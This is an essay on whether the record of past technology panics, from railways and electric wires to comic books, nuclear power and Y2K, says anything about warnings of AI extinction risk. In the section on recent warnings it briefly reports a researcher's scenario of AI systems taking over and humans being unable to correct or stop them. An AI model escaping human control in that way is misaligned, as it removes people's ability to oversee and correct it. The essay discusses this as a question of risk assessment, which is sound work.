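# Extinction Fears and Social-Harm Fears: Does the Record of Technology Panics Apply to AI Risk?

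## The argument from past panics and the objection about scale

A technology panic is public alarm about a new technology that people later widely judge to have been out of proportion to the harm. Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old press cuttings, has examples about electricity, bicycles, elevators and radio. Since 2023, when prominent computer scientists jointly warned that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction, doubters have often argued that earlier fears came to nothing and that the fear of AI probably will too. Others object that the feared harms differ too much in scale for the comparison to hold, since people worried that the bicycle would ruin women's health, not that it would exterminate humanity.

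Both sides usually make their point in a sentence or two, in interviews, newsletters and opinion columns, and leave most of the reasoning unstated. Written out, the argument from past panics has three premises and a conclusion:

1. New technologies regularly cause public alarm.
2. The alarm regularly proves excessive.
3. The present alarm about AI is another instance of alarm about a new technology.
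4. So the present alarm about AI is probably excessive.

The argument uses a pattern in past cases to infer a likely result in a new one, so a single alarm that turned out right does not refute it. The argument is weaker if many past alarms turned out right, or if the AI alarm differs from them in a relevant way.

### Who makes the argument

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen (2023), a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave the argument a form that others have since taken up. He wrote that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting and cars to radio and the internet, has set off a moral panic, which he defines as a "social contagion" that convinces people the technology will "destroy the world, or society, or both". He also conceded that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes and that a panic may begin with a legitimate concern,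 points that shorter versions of the argument tend to omit. So by his own account, calling a fear a panic does not show that it is unfounded. He argues separately that the idea that AI will decide to kill people is a "category error", because AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, with no goals of its own. He uses the history of panics mainly to explain why so many people believe something that he rejects on other grounds.

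Andrew Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain, put more weight on the history itself. In *Existential Risk?*, a letter in his newsletter, Ng (2023) called Andreessen's point about panics sound and cited examples from Pessimists Archive of fears that novels would corrupt the young, elevators would cause brain fever, recorded sound would harm babies, and cars were "on a mission to destroy the world". He said the fear of AI felt similar but was "more intense" and had "buy-in from prominent scientists", and he promised to talk to people who took the danger seriously. In December 2023 he told a US Senate forum that the odds of AI causing human extinction were roughly one in 10 million over a century, as Constantin (2026) recounts in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*. In September 2026 he told Bloomberg TV that the warnings were "much more science fiction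 than science", and he accused AI companies of spreading fear to get attention and influence government rules.

James A. Lewis shows no such caution in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. He calls AI "the latest in a series of panics" and says that all of them proved wrong. His list includes a magazine's 1964 announcement that the world had entered an age of famine, warnings in the early 1970s that the Earth could not sustain 4 billion people (it now holds 8 billion), and a 2019 forecast that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions.

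The list supports Lewis's argument less well than his summary suggests. It includes Covid-19 among catastrophes "none of which ever occurred", though by his own count the disease killed 7 million people. It also includes famine, population growth and pandemics, which are not new technologies. And Lewis makes an exception for nuclear weapons, which he considers the only technology that has ever had the potential for existential catastrophe. The history he cites against alarm therefore includes at least one justified alarm about a danger on the largest scale.

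Sarah Guo, the founder of the venture capital firm Conviction, summed up the argument from past panics at a DealBook Summit, a New York Times conference. She said people had at some point seen "everything from trains to electricity" as the end of the world.

The argument became prominent again in September 2026, after a young researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives. In *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, Marie Boran (2026), a columnist for an Irish technology site, listed past fears from the Victorian "bicycle face" to grey goo, the idea that self-replicating nanomachines could consume the biosphere. She predicted that in 30 years someone would be writing a column about the Great AI Panic of the 2020s. Like Ng, she acknowledged that something was new, in her case that the loudest alarms now come from "AI's own architects rather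 than outside moralists".

Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, described the history of technology as "littered with such apocalyptic warnings". His favourite example is the millennium bug, a fault in the way computers stored dates, which people expected to crash aircraft at midnight on 31 December 1999. Pitcher, who worked on the problem in the British Cabinet Office, says nothing happened "because we were on top of it". If he is right, the bug is a poor example for premise 2 because it was an averted harm, meaning a predicted harm that did not occur at least partly because people acted on the warning.

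### The warning and the objection

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the one-sentence statement that prompted Ng's letter. Its signatories urged the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the scientists behind modern neural networks. The statement makes an extinction claim, meaning a claim that a technology could kill every human being.

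Warnings from late 2026 include dates and numbers. Ball's sceptical account, *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the probability of AI wiping out humanity within the next decade at above 10 per cent, and that Hinton called this estimate "not unreasonable".

Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, warned in November of a slightly different danger, an AI takeover. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes the opening of his Toronto lectures, where he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He means that AI systems would pursue goals and "call the shots", and that a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one person against the US military. Such a loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct or stop the machines that shape their future, could happen without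 everybody dying, though Christiano thinks it "reasonably likely" that many people would die. Speaking as a private citizen, he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

These figures show that the argument's conclusion is ambiguous. An "excessive" alarm may be about nothing, or it may exaggerate a real danger. For most social worries the difference hardly matters, because if a predicted harm is modest and exaggerated tenfold, the actual harm is small. But if Hubinger's 10 per cent is ten times too high, there is still a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies within a decade. Hubinger would have to be wrong by a factor of a million to get down to Ng's figure, and by even more after adjusting for the fact that Ng's figure covers a century. A history of exaggeration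 may therefore be quite good evidence that an estimate is too high, but weak evidence that the risk is negligible.

The objection about scale is that past panics were about social harm, whereas the AI warning is that humanity may go extinct. Social-harm claims are claims that a technology will damage morals, minds, health, jobs or public order, but that humanity will survive. In September 2026, the technology writer M.G. Siegler described this contrast in *AI's "No Fate" Future*. He wrote that people at the leading laboratories no longer say that their work will "just be bad for society in some way" and now say that it will kill us (Siegler, 2026).

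The objection combines a historical claim, that the old panics were about social harm, with an inference, that we can therefore learn little from their failure about a warning of extinction. A reader can accept the historical claim and still reject the inference.

The historical claim contradicts what several proponents say. Andreessen says people feared for the world as well as for society, Guo says they saw trains and electricity as the end of the world, and one of Ng's four examples mentions the world's destruction. Much of this may be loose talk, and only checking what people feared at the time, case by case, can show whether it is more than that. Boran's column shows how easily the two kinds of fear are conflated. She treats bicycle face, a supposed ailment of individual riders, as the same sort of foolishness as grey goo, which would have consumed every living thing.

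In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) bases his version of the argument on failed forecasts of doom, with little about morals or health. After the First World War, a British prime minister predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau declared that the world was moving "ineluctably towards a third world war", a nuclear one, and that nothing could prevent it. The objection that earlier alarms were about corrupted youth does not apply to these cases. They are open to other doubts, since the end of European civilisation falls short of the end of humanity, and the fact that a nuclear war did not break out is little evidence of what it would have done. Still, anyone who dismisses the history on grounds of scale has to address Mueller's cases separately.

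Mueller also complains that today's forecasters have protected themselves against being proved wrong. If everyone is alive in ten years, people who gave extinction a 10 per cent chance can say they were "90 percent right". He is correct that survival would not refute them, but the same is true of any single forecast that gives a probability, including a forecast of rain. Judging forecasters therefore requires a run of similar cases.

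Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their short answer on the book's website, *Aren’t people always panicking and overreacting to things?*, does not use the point about scale, though one might expect them to press it harder than anyone. They agree that people overreact but add that this "doesn't mean that nothing is ever actually dangerous", and they give three examples. Some people in Germany in 1935 saw the signs and left, while others dismissed the warnings as alarmist and died. Chlorofluorocarbons were destroying the ozone layer until an international treaty banned them. The threat of nuclear annihilation was real, and humanity acted to prevent it. Yudkowsky and Soares reject both ignoring every supposed technological risk and believing in every one, and conclude that one has to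 look at the details of each case.

This is a good answer to anyone who holds that such alarms are always wrong, as Lewis nearly does. It is weaker against the numbered argument, which is qualified by "probably". People can look at the details and still want to know how often warnings of this sort have been right, especially when experts disagree about the details and an outsider can't judge between them. Ozone and nuclear war do count against premise 2. How much they count depends on how many other alarms were mistaken, and a handful of chosen examples, whether theirs or Lewis's, can't show that.

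### Reference classes, base rates and disanalogies

In forecasting, a reference class is the group of past cases that forecasters compare with a new case to estimate the probability of an outcome. The base rate is the share of cases in that class that had that outcome. A disanalogy is a difference between two cases that affects whether a conclusion about one applies to the other.

Suppose a mechanic has told a driver twelve times that some part of her car, such as the heater, the radio or a window motor, was about to fail. She ignored him every time, and eleven of the twelve parts lasted for years. Now he says the brakes are about to fail. His earlier warnings are the reference class, and the base rate of mistaken warnings is eleven in twelve, or about 92 per cent.

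The earlier warnings concerned her comfort, but this one concerns her life. That gives her an excellent reason to check the brakes, since ignoring a real fault could kill her, but it does not yet give her any reason to think the mechanic is right. For that, she needs to know whether the seriousness of a fault affects how accurate his warnings are. If he measures brake pads with a gauge and only guesses about heaters, then 92 per cent overstates the chance that he is wrong this time. But he may also be readier to exaggerate about brakes than about radios, because frightened customers pay up faster.

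Likewise, a difference between AI risk and past panics matters to the argument from past panics only if it bears on how often such alarms are wrong. The size of the claimed harm makes a warning more dangerous to ignore, but it doesn't by itself make the warning more likely to be true. In one respect it makes the warning less likely, because extinction includes mass death and so can never be more probable than mass death. Someone who predicts extinction therefore has more to prove. The objection about scale needs a further fact, for instance that people who predict extinction tend to have better evidence than people who predicted brain fever from elevators. Ng and Boran each point to a candidate when they grant that this alarm comes from scientists and from the people who build the technology. If insiders' alarms are right more often than outsiders' alarms, that is a real difference, but it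 concerns who gives the warning and would also apply to warnings of social harm.

Premise 2 also has a gap, because none of these writers gives a base rate. Pessimists Archive gathers alarms that now look foolish, so it cannot show what share of all alarms were foolish. In margin notes on Andreessen's essay, the critic Alan Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted bad outcomes from a technology and, if so, where those people are in the archive. The driver would have the same problem if she had written down only the warnings that came to nothing. She would also get a different rate if she counted only warnings about brakes, or warnings from every mechanic in town, and choosing which warnings to count is a problem in itself.

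Three conclusions about the record of technology panics are then possible. The record may be inapplicable, if social-harm claims and extinction claims are right or wrong for such different reasons that the failure of one kind is no evidence about the other. It may be weaker evidence, so that someone who learns about the bicycle and the elevator should doubt the AI warning a little more than before, but less than if those alarms had also been about extinction. Or it may be equally strong evidence, if alarm about new technology turns out to be wrong at about the same rate whatever people fear. People who raise the objection about scale often talk as though it established that the record is inapplicable. To establish that, they would have to rule out even a slight general tendency to overrate unfamiliar dangers, because such a tendency would give the failed alarms some bearing on the AI warning.

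## What the standard examples of technology panic alleged

People who argue from past panics sometimes support the objection about scale without meaning to. Magid (2024), in *Fears of Generative AI Reminiscent of Past Moral Panics*, quotes the one-sentence warning about extinction and replies that there is "nothing new about negative scenarios around new technologies". He recalls the scribes who asked Genoa to outlaw the printing press in 1474, the worry that telephones would cause deafness, and the fear that the Kodak camera would end privacy. He then says past panics tended to share fears about children, bodies, morals, privacy, minds, jobs and relationships, but he does not include extinction in that list.

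One writer's list can't settle what people feared. To compare cases, it helps to sort the claims by how much of humanity the harm would reach:

1. Moral corruption: people behave worse.
2. Bodily or mental injury: individuals fall ill, go mad or die.
3. Damage to jobs or public order.
4. Collapse of a nation or of civilisation.
5. Death of the species.

The order does not reflect how bad a harm is for its victims, since a live wire that kills a worker harms him more than a machine that takes his job. The first three levels are social-harm claims. The fourth, collapse, would be far worse but would leave survivors, so only the fifth is an extinction claim.

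Words such as "apocalypse" are a poor guide to the level of harm being alleged. In 1998 Senator Robert Bennett said that when people asked him whether the millennium bug would end the world, he told them he didn't know. But the possibilities he then described, quoted in FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*, were a "bump in the road" and a devastating worldwide recession. An account of the "Tech Panic Cycle" republished by the Genetic Literacy Project includes the line "The tech apocalypse never arrives", although it starts from alarm about AI encroaching on human creativity. A serious extinction claim needs a mechanism, meaning an account of how the technology would reach and kill everyone, so that other people can check it.

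Sarah Guo's remark that people once saw trains and electricity as the end of the world prompted one essayist, who takes the danger from AI seriously, to look for such claims. The essayist tried every search term that seemed relevant to electricity and the end of the world, questioned a chatbot at length, and read about a handful of other technologies. The essayist found no credible person who had predicted that trains, electricity or civilian nuclear power would destroy humanity, but did find fears that a particle collider would end the world, mostly among people outside physics. This evidence is useful but limited, because the essayist chose a few cases by hand, expected the result and admitted that the search was not exhaustive. The finding holds up well for trains and electricity, but nuclear power is more complicated.

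### Railways and electric wires

In Victorian Britain, newspapers ran stories about "railway madmen", passengers who lost their minds on a train and attacked the people around them. The historian Milne-Smith, in *On the trail of madness*, calls such episodes "(micro) media panics". People proposed two ways that railways could endanger passengers. The first was that the speed, motion and noise of a train could overwhelm the brain. The psychiatrist Henry Maudsley had argued in 1867 that mental disorder should increase as mental life grew more complex, and ianVisits' *How steam trains drove Victorians to acts of madness* connects his theory with the worry that railways overtaxed the mind. The second was that passengers could not leave their small compartments while the train was moving, so anyone who shared one with a violent stranger was trapped.

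Railways also did real damage. Grant reports in *The rise and fall of railway spine* that by 1864 they were causing 36 deaths and 700 injuries a year in Britain. Some passengers walked away from a collision apparently unhurt and fell ill days or weeks later. The medical journal *The Lancet* described broken sleep, dreams of collisions and noises in the ears, and other survivors suffered paralysis or memory loss, so doctors had real symptoms to explain. A crash could indeed injure someone without leaving a visible wound, although the idea that ordinary train travel drove people insane has not lasted. Americans spoke of "railway neurosis", which American Heritage compares to the modern fear of flying, a fear for one's own life. These injuries and fears all belong at the second level.

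The alarm over electric wires in New York belongs there too, and it had much better grounds. Companies had strung a tangle of wires above the streets, some carrying high-voltage current for arc lights, and the city had failed to get them buried. *Fearing electricity* (Sullivan, 1995) traces a panic that grew through the 1880s and peaked in 1889 after a series of horrible accidents. In the most notorious, a Western Union lineman died in the wires above a lunchtime crowd, and the New York Times reported that "blue flames issued from his mouth and nostrils" (quoted by the History News Network).

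In October 1889 the Wilmington News' *Death in the Wires* reported the view of the city's mayor, Hugh Grant, that no insulation could make the wires safe, and Thomas Edison, the best-known electrical inventor in the country, agreed with him. According to American Heritage, Alexander Welsh, an assistant of Edison's, wrote that wherever people saw the big white electric lights they could know that "death lurks overhead". The Worcester Spy put the toll at two or three men a week, though this newspaper figure may be too high. The mechanism was simple enough for anyone who had seen the lineman die to understand.

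Like some of the people who now warn about AI, Edison built the kind of technology he warned about. But he sold direct current, and the wires he attacked mostly carried his competitors' alternating current, so his warning also helped his business. J.I.C. Clarke of the New York Journal also wrote to ask him for a statement, saying the public wanted "a strong word from a strong man". Edison was still largely right about the danger, so an insider's warning can be both self-interested and correct.

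Fears of electricity could go beyond shocks. Shells and Pebbles' *Wired Fears* (2024) discusses a fictional Italian villager, Padron Cipolla, who blames the telegraph for a drought and cites the local pharmacist as his authority. He fears for the local harvest, not for humanity. According to Sullivan, New Yorkers mostly found electricity impossible to give up despite their fear. They wanted the wires underground, which was reasonable.

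Both alarms were mainly about injury and death, and both technologies were killing people at the time. Neither alarm fits the description "moral or social" that people who raise the objection about scale often use for past panics. The wire alarm hardly counts as a technology panic, because the fear was not far out of proportion to the harm, so a writer who lists fear of electricity among the follies of the past is counting a fairly accurate warning as a mistake.

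### Comic books

The American campaign against comic books in the 1950s comes closest to what people usually mean by a moral panic. Its leading figure was Fredric Wertham, a psychiatrist who based his 1954 book *Seduction of the Innocent* on his own case studies of young people. He argued that comics encouraged juvenile delinquency because children who read about violence, sex and crime would imitate them and come to accept them. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Wertham, Fredric*, he also found Wonder Woman's golden lasso perverse and saw homosexuality in the partnership of Batman and Robin.

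The book helped bring about televised Senate hearings in 1954, and the publishers adopted a self-censorship code the same year. An Illinois News Bureau article describes the effect on the once enormous industry as "decimation".

Decades later Carol Tilley, a professor of library science, went through Wertham's private papers. She told Boing Boing (2013) that she had gone looking for letters from librarians, but by the end of the first day had noticed inconsistencies between his sources and his book. She found that he had changed children's ages, distorted their words and left out other likely causes of their troubles. *Comic book readers at the center of Fredric Wertham´s lies* (Tilley, 2019) follows up on some of the readers he had studied.

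Tilley's discovery removes the evidence for Wertham's claim, but it doesn't prove that comics harmed no one. Wertham's claims were about morals and delinquency, which are harms at the first and third levels. Even if he had been right, comics would not have threatened human survival, so the objection about scale describes this case accurately.

The case also shows that a credentialed expert's warning may be worthless. Wertham had professional training, direct contact with patients and an audience in the Senate, but other people could not see his case notes, so they could not check his evidence. This defect would have been just as serious in a warning about extinction.

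### Nuclear power

Fears of civilian nuclear power covered more of the scale than those in any of the three earlier cases. The historian Spencer Weart reports surveys in which Americans and Japanese dreaded reactor accidents more than any other modern risk except nuclear war. Some of the feared harms were political. *Nuclear Fears* (Schneier, 2012) repeats Weart's example of a widely read book from the late 1970s, whose author thought the nuclear industry was driving people into a "robotic slave society", which would be a catastrophe but one that people would survive.

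Others spoke of extinction. Helen Caldicott, an Australian-born physician, became one of the best-known opponents of nuclear technology after her book on the dangers of nuclear power, *Nuclear Madness*, came out in 1978 (later edition, Caldicott 1994). She wrote that nuclear technology "threatens life on our planet with extinction" because radioactive pollutants would contaminate air, food and water.

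This is an exception to the essayist's finding, though its size is debatable. The mechanism does not support the full claim. Caldicott concluded that contamination could become a health hazard "far greater than any plague humanity has ever experienced", but the Black Death left most Europeans alive, and something much worse could still leave many survivors. It is also unclear which technology she meant, because "nuclear technology" includes weapons, and a review in The Texas Observer (1994) describes the original book as anti-nuclear in general more than anti-war. Weart thinks the public mixed weapons and reactors in a similar way. He told Physics World's *Nuclear fear revisited* that much of the fear of reactors was "displaced fear of nuclear war".

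In a 1975 speech, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader said that a pound of plutonium, a metal that reactors produce, could kill eight billion people, about twice the world's population at the time. The physicist Bernard Cohen (1985), in *The Myth of Plutonium Toxicity*, reports the claim as eight billion cancers and says it has no scientific basis. He sent Nader his papers but never received a reply.

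Nader's number looks like a quantity of poison divided by a lethal dose, which leaves out how the poison would get into people. Works in Progress' *The most dangerous substance known to man* (2023), an essay in favour of nuclear power, explains that a sheet of paper stops the radiation from plutonium, so the metal has to get inside the body to do harm. Even if someone ground it into fine dust and put the right amount in the right part of every person's lungs, deaths per pound would be 4,000 times lower than Nader's number. By the essay's figures, nuclear weapons tests up to 1963 had already released about 4,000 kilograms of plutonium into the atmosphere, nearly 9,000 times Nader's pound, and roughly a quarter of a gram of it, or one part in 16 million, ended up in human bodies.

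The essay also rejects the usual assumption that slow and fast doses of radiation do equal damage. Many specialists would dispute that rejection, but the argument about delivery does not depend on it. The radiation expert Ralph Lapp made the delivery argument in a debate with Nader, pointing out that one could say the same of air. A small bubble injected into the bloodstream in the right way can be fatal, so in that sense everyone is surrounded by enough air to kill humanity many times over.

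Prominent people made claims about nuclear power that sounded like extinction claims. These claims failed because the mechanism for extinction was missing or too weak. Critics could show this by examining the claims, without waiting to see whether humanity survived.

### The millennium bug

The millennium bug, or Y2K, came from the habit of storing years as two digits, so that a computer might read 2000 as 1900. People made claims about it at almost every level of the scale. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which the United Nations sponsored to coordinate repairs, described four serious risks: economic and social harm from computer failures, public overreaction such as bank runs, political instability, and a loss of confidence in information technology. Some organisations also expected whole electricity grids to fail, which could have killed people in a northern winter. At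 the far end, disaster enthusiasts used the acronym TEOTWAWKI ("The End of The World As We Know It"). As the last four words suggest, most of them had in mind a collapse they could survive with bottled water and canned food.

In its February 1999 report, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem dismissed talk of "the death of civilization" as greatly exaggerated. The committee had no data to suggest a nationwide social or economic collapse, but it expected some disruption, possibly significant.

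The one scenario that came close to extinction was a computer fault setting off a nuclear war, in which the weapons rather than the fault would have done the killing. In early 1999, The Nation's *The 'Nightmare Scenario'* described how a date error could make a warning system report an attack that was not happening, or leave the commander of a launch site without communications. In the worst case, accidental nuclear war and reactor meltdowns would "return the planet to the insects". The article gave a mechanism, but the claim was heavily qualified. It drew on a report by the British American Security Information Council, which thought an accidental launch highly improbable, and John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists called the risk of war "small" but "finite". The federation's own F.A.S. Public Interest Report said that "probably nothing" would happen to American nuclear forces,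 because a fault was far more likely to stop a missile from launching than to launch one. The night passed quietly, but that does not show that the small risk had been zero.

The objection's historical claim is therefore right about what most people feared in these five cases, but wrong if it means that nobody spoke of extinction. It also needs rewording, because "Past panics were about morals and society" fits the panic over comic books but not the fears of trains, wires and reactors, which frightened people because they might cause injury or death.

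Whether Y2K was a false alarm is a separate question. A warning is a false alarm if its stated conditions were met and the predicted harm did not follow. The Y2K warning was that computers would fail unless people repaired them, and people repaired a great many. The Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), put American spending at about $100 billion and judged the effort justified. The fault was real in at least some systems, because some errors occurred despite the repairs. Medicare payments arrived late, credit card companies billed some customers twice, and a spy satellite worked less well than it should have.

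The economist John Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, makes the strongest case that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and work there covered only critical systems. Many small businesses and schools in richer countries did almost nothing. These places should have suffered if the bug was as dangerous as people said, but they had hardly any trouble. Quiggin also cites an estimate by the consulting firm Gartner that 35 per cent of failures would occur during 1999, as organisations entered the 2000 financial year. That implies about twice as many failures in 2000 as in 1999. Since nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, Quiggin reasons that none should have been expected in 2000 either. He recommends "fix on failure", which means repairing most systems only after they break.

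Defenders of the repairs reply that the comparison with Italy is misleading. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argues that the Italian and Spanish governments were less visible than the American and British ones, but that large corporations in Italy and Spain worked on the problem as they did everywhere. Starting late was also cheaper. The Cooperation Center reports that repairing a line of code cost $1 to $2 in 1996 but only a few pennies later, because automated tools had improved, and that latecomers could use what others had learned about which devices were at risk. Quiggin answers that if copying the early starters worked so well, Australia should have done the same. That is a good argument against Australia's spending, but copying was possible only because other countries had started early.

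The Senate committee and the Cooperation Center were assessing an effort they had helped to lead, and Quiggin had published sceptical articles about Y2K in 1999, so neither side was detached. There is also little independent research to decide between them. In a later post, *Y2K*, Quiggin says that almost no serious peer-reviewed work ever assessed how bad the problem was. He also grants that programmers in large organisations experienced the repairs as a huge effort that fixed plenty of bugs.

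Y2K is best read as several warnings with different results. The warning to banks was about software left unrepaired, so a bank that rewrote its payment software and had an uneventful New Year is a case of averted harm, not evidence that the warning was mistaken. For a school that did nothing and had no trouble, the warning was a false alarm. Much of the talk of collapse depended on embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, power stations and other equipment, and that fear was mostly a false alarm too. In late 1998 and early 1999 experts projected that 2 to 3 per cent of these chips would fail, but testing late in 1999 pointed to 0.001 per cent.

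The distinction affects any base rate calculated from these cases. If a driver replaces a part because her mechanic warned her about it, and the car keeps running, that does not show the mechanic was wrong. Similarly, counting Y2K as a simple false alarm overstates how often alarms are wrong, and the error grows with the number of warnings that people acted on. But people whose predictions failed can also easily claim that the problem was fixed. A harm should count as averted only if there is evidence of a real fault and of work that removed it. Such evidence exists for Y2K faults in large organisations' software, but not for the predictions that Y2K would end the world.

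## Early fears of human extinction and of rule by machines

Few of the people who raised the five standard alarms spoke of extinction. The critics of comic books may have considered the possibility and ruled it out, but the people who raised the oldest alarms can't have, because for most of history people did not think that humanity could die out.

### How human extinction became thinkable

People have always told stories about the end of the world. In *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, adapted from his book *X-Risk*, the historian Thomas Moynihan (2020) explains why these stories were not about extinction. Extinction means that the species disappears for good while the universe carries on without it. In myth and religion, the end has a moral purpose and something of value survives, whether in an afterlife, in the gods or in a new creation. Ancient philosophers who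 described great catastrophes expected nature to replace whatever it lost. Plato thought disasters had wiped out earlier humanities in an endless cycle, and Lucretius thought our world might perish but that time would remake it. Later, once astronomers had shown that the Earth was one planet among many, educated Europeans tended to assume that the others were inhabited too, so humanlike life would go on elsewhere.

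In *Human Extinction* (2024), the philosopher Émile Torres traces the idea from the early Greeks to the present. Torres wrote in Salon (2023) that only about two centuries ago, nearly everyone in the Western world would have called human extinction impossible.

Fossils and astronomy gradually changed people's minds about extinction. RealClearBooks' *The End of Us* (2020) reports that in 1756 the French naturalist Buffon imagined another form of life taking humanity's place if our species were "annihilated". In 1773 the astronomer Lalande calculated the chance of a comet hitting the Earth. By 1800 Georges Cuvier had identified 23 extinct species from their remains, which made it hard to keep believing that species never die out. In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), a pandemic kills off humanity while the rest of nature survives.

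In all these cases the cause of extinction was natural. Moynihan credits the Russian writer Vladimir Odoevsky with the first speculation that humans might exterminate themselves. In 1844 Odoevsky imagined people blowing themselves up after overcrowding the world and using up its resources. Even after the First World War, most thinkers who considered human self-extermination saw it as a remote possibility. Governments became concerned about it only with the arrival of nuclear weapons.

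The scribes who asked Genoa to outlaw the printing press in 1474 could hardly have warned of human extinction, so their silence about it is very weak evidence that they thought the press harmless to the species. That explanation does not apply to every old panic. When Fredric Wertham attacked comic books, the hydrogen bomb already existed and his generation knew very well what extinction meant. They did not accuse comics of threatening it, presumably because nobody could see how a comic could kill everyone. The Victorians are an intermediate case. Railways spread after Shelley's novel, but people then could picture a comet or a plague ending humanity more easily than a machine.

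### The extinction panic of the 1920s

By the 1920s the idea was familiar enough for famous people to use it in public. In *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule*, Tyler Austin Harper (2024), who studies the history of Western fears about extinction, uses the term "extinction panics" for short, intense periods of pessimism about humanity's future. He thinks that rapid changes in science, technology and world politics cause these panics, and that they fade as people get used to the changes. His main example is the decade after the First World War and the influenza pandemic. That decade is the best evidence against the claim that past alarms were never about extinction.

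In September 1924, Winston Churchill published an essay, *Shall we all commit suicide?*, in Nash's Pall Mall Magazine. He wrote that mankind now had "the tools by which it can unfailingly accomplish its own extermination". He wondered whether a bomb no bigger than an orange might one day destroy a township, and he foresaw explosive aircraft without pilots and the deliberate spreading of disease. The historian David Freeman (2010), in *Churchill Asks the Perennial Question*, quotes the biographer Martin Gilbert's view that the essay had more impact than anything else Churchill wrote at the time.

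The novelist H.G. Wells, a socialist, was just as gloomy. He predicted that humanity's failure to learn from the war would lead to new wars, hunger and social breakdown, and eventually to "complete extinction or to a degradation beyond our present understanding". The biologist J.B.S. Haldane wrote that if people could use the energy inside the atom, he knew of nothing short of divine intervention that would save humanity from annihilation.

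Others feared non-military machines. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), artificial workers called robots rise up and wipe out humanity. When the play opened in Tokyo, it convinced Makoto Nishimura, a Japanese biology professor, that artificial humans might destroy natural ones. According to Harper, Nishimura responded by trying to build benevolent robots. The detective novelist R. Austin Freeman argued in *Social Decay and Regeneration* (1921) that dependence on technology was driving humanity towards degradation and even annihilation, and the New York Times reviewed the book enthusiastically.

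Harper interprets these fears as "elite panics", which powerful people create and spread when social change threatens their position. If he is right, we know why certain people were afraid, but not whether they were mistaken. Churchill may well have been anxious about his class, but he still gave a fair description of weapons that nobody had yet made.

Harper also says that such panics recede, and he finds this encouraging. But a panic can recede while the danger grows. If the one he describes had died down by the late 1930s, it did so just as physicists were discovering how to split the uranium atom. He partly concedes this when he says that some later fears, those of the Cold War, "were grounded in all-too-real threats". He does not dismiss the present alarm, and he wants governments to treat AI as an urgent priority. He objects mainly to the fatalism of people who think humanity is bound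 to destroy itself.

### Which of the interwar warnings were wrong

The authors of these warnings made several claims at once, and the claims turned out differently.

The forecasts about weapons were good. Wells said a future scientific war would make the biggest bombs of 1918 look like "little crackers", and within about twenty years a single bomb had destroyed most of Hiroshima. Churchill's suggestion that a bomb no bigger than an orange might destroy a town was not far off either.

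Churchill was wrong, however, to say that mankind already had the means to exterminate itself, because no weapon of 1924 could have done that. Elsewhere in the essay he claimed only that an evenly matched war might ruin the world and enormously reduce the human race, which would still leave survivors. Much of his fear was of poison gas, which was cruel but unlikely to kill everyone. *Callinicus* (Haldane, 1925), a short book defending chemical warfare, reported that mustard gas had caused 150,000 casualties in the British Army. Fewer than 4,000 of these men died, about one in 40, and only about 700 were left permanently unfit.

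Harper points out that governments signed the Geneva Protocol against chemical and biological weapons in 1925, less than a year after Churchill's essay, and that armies did not use gas on European battlefields in the Second World War. The treaty may have helped avert a great deal of suffering, though not extinction, and fear of retaliation may also have contributed.

Haldane's remark about the atom is the most instructive of the interwar warnings because it reads differently in context. Harper quotes it as a prophecy, but in *Callinicus* it is a conditional sentence, and Haldane immediately adds that the condition is remote. He reasoned that physicists could not build tools small enough to take a nucleus apart, so they had to bombard it with particles, of which perhaps one in a million hit. He compared this to firing keys at a safe door from a machine gun a mile away. He expected the problem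 to remain unsolved when a successor of his was lecturing to holidaymakers on the moon.

The first atomic bombs exploded 20 years later, 24 years before anyone set foot on the moon. Haldane had assumed that each nucleus would need its own well-aimed shot, but in a chain reaction, a uranium nucleus that splits releases particles that split others. His reassurance failed much more clearly than his warning did. A collection of alarms that now look foolish will never include false reassurances like his, though relying on them would have been far more dangerous than believing the alarms.

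Haldane's warning was also only partly right. Its condition has been met since 1945, and humanity has survived without any obvious divine intervention, so the sentence, taken literally, is a failed prediction so far. He was right that the atom would give people terrible powers of destruction, but he assumed too quickly that they would use them. No war has yet shown whether a full nuclear exchange, with the cold and darkness that might follow, could kill everyone.

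Some interwar thinkers made extinction claims that look mistaken. Harper (2021), in *Elites Against Extinction*, a review of Moynihan's *X-Risk*, complains that the word "eugenics" never appears in the book's 424 pages, though eugenicists were among the people keenest to talk about human extinction. They thought the wrong people were having too many children and that the species would decay as a result. In 1936 the biologist Julian Huxley declared that unless eugenics was widely adopted, "humanity will gradually destroy itself". Most countries later turned against eugenics, and there is no sign of the decay he predicted. He said "gradually", so the decay could still come, but this is about as close to a false alarm as a slow prediction can get. However, Huxley was warning about heredity, not a new technology.

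Huxley was no better at recognising real danger. Soon after Hiroshima, he suggested to a crowd of about 18,000 people at Madison Square Garden that dropping a few hundred atomic bombs on the polar regions could melt the ice and give the world a more pleasant climate.

As for the fears about machines, *R.U.R.* is a play and made no prediction that could have been wrong. But Nishimura thought the idea was a real possibility, as others had before him.

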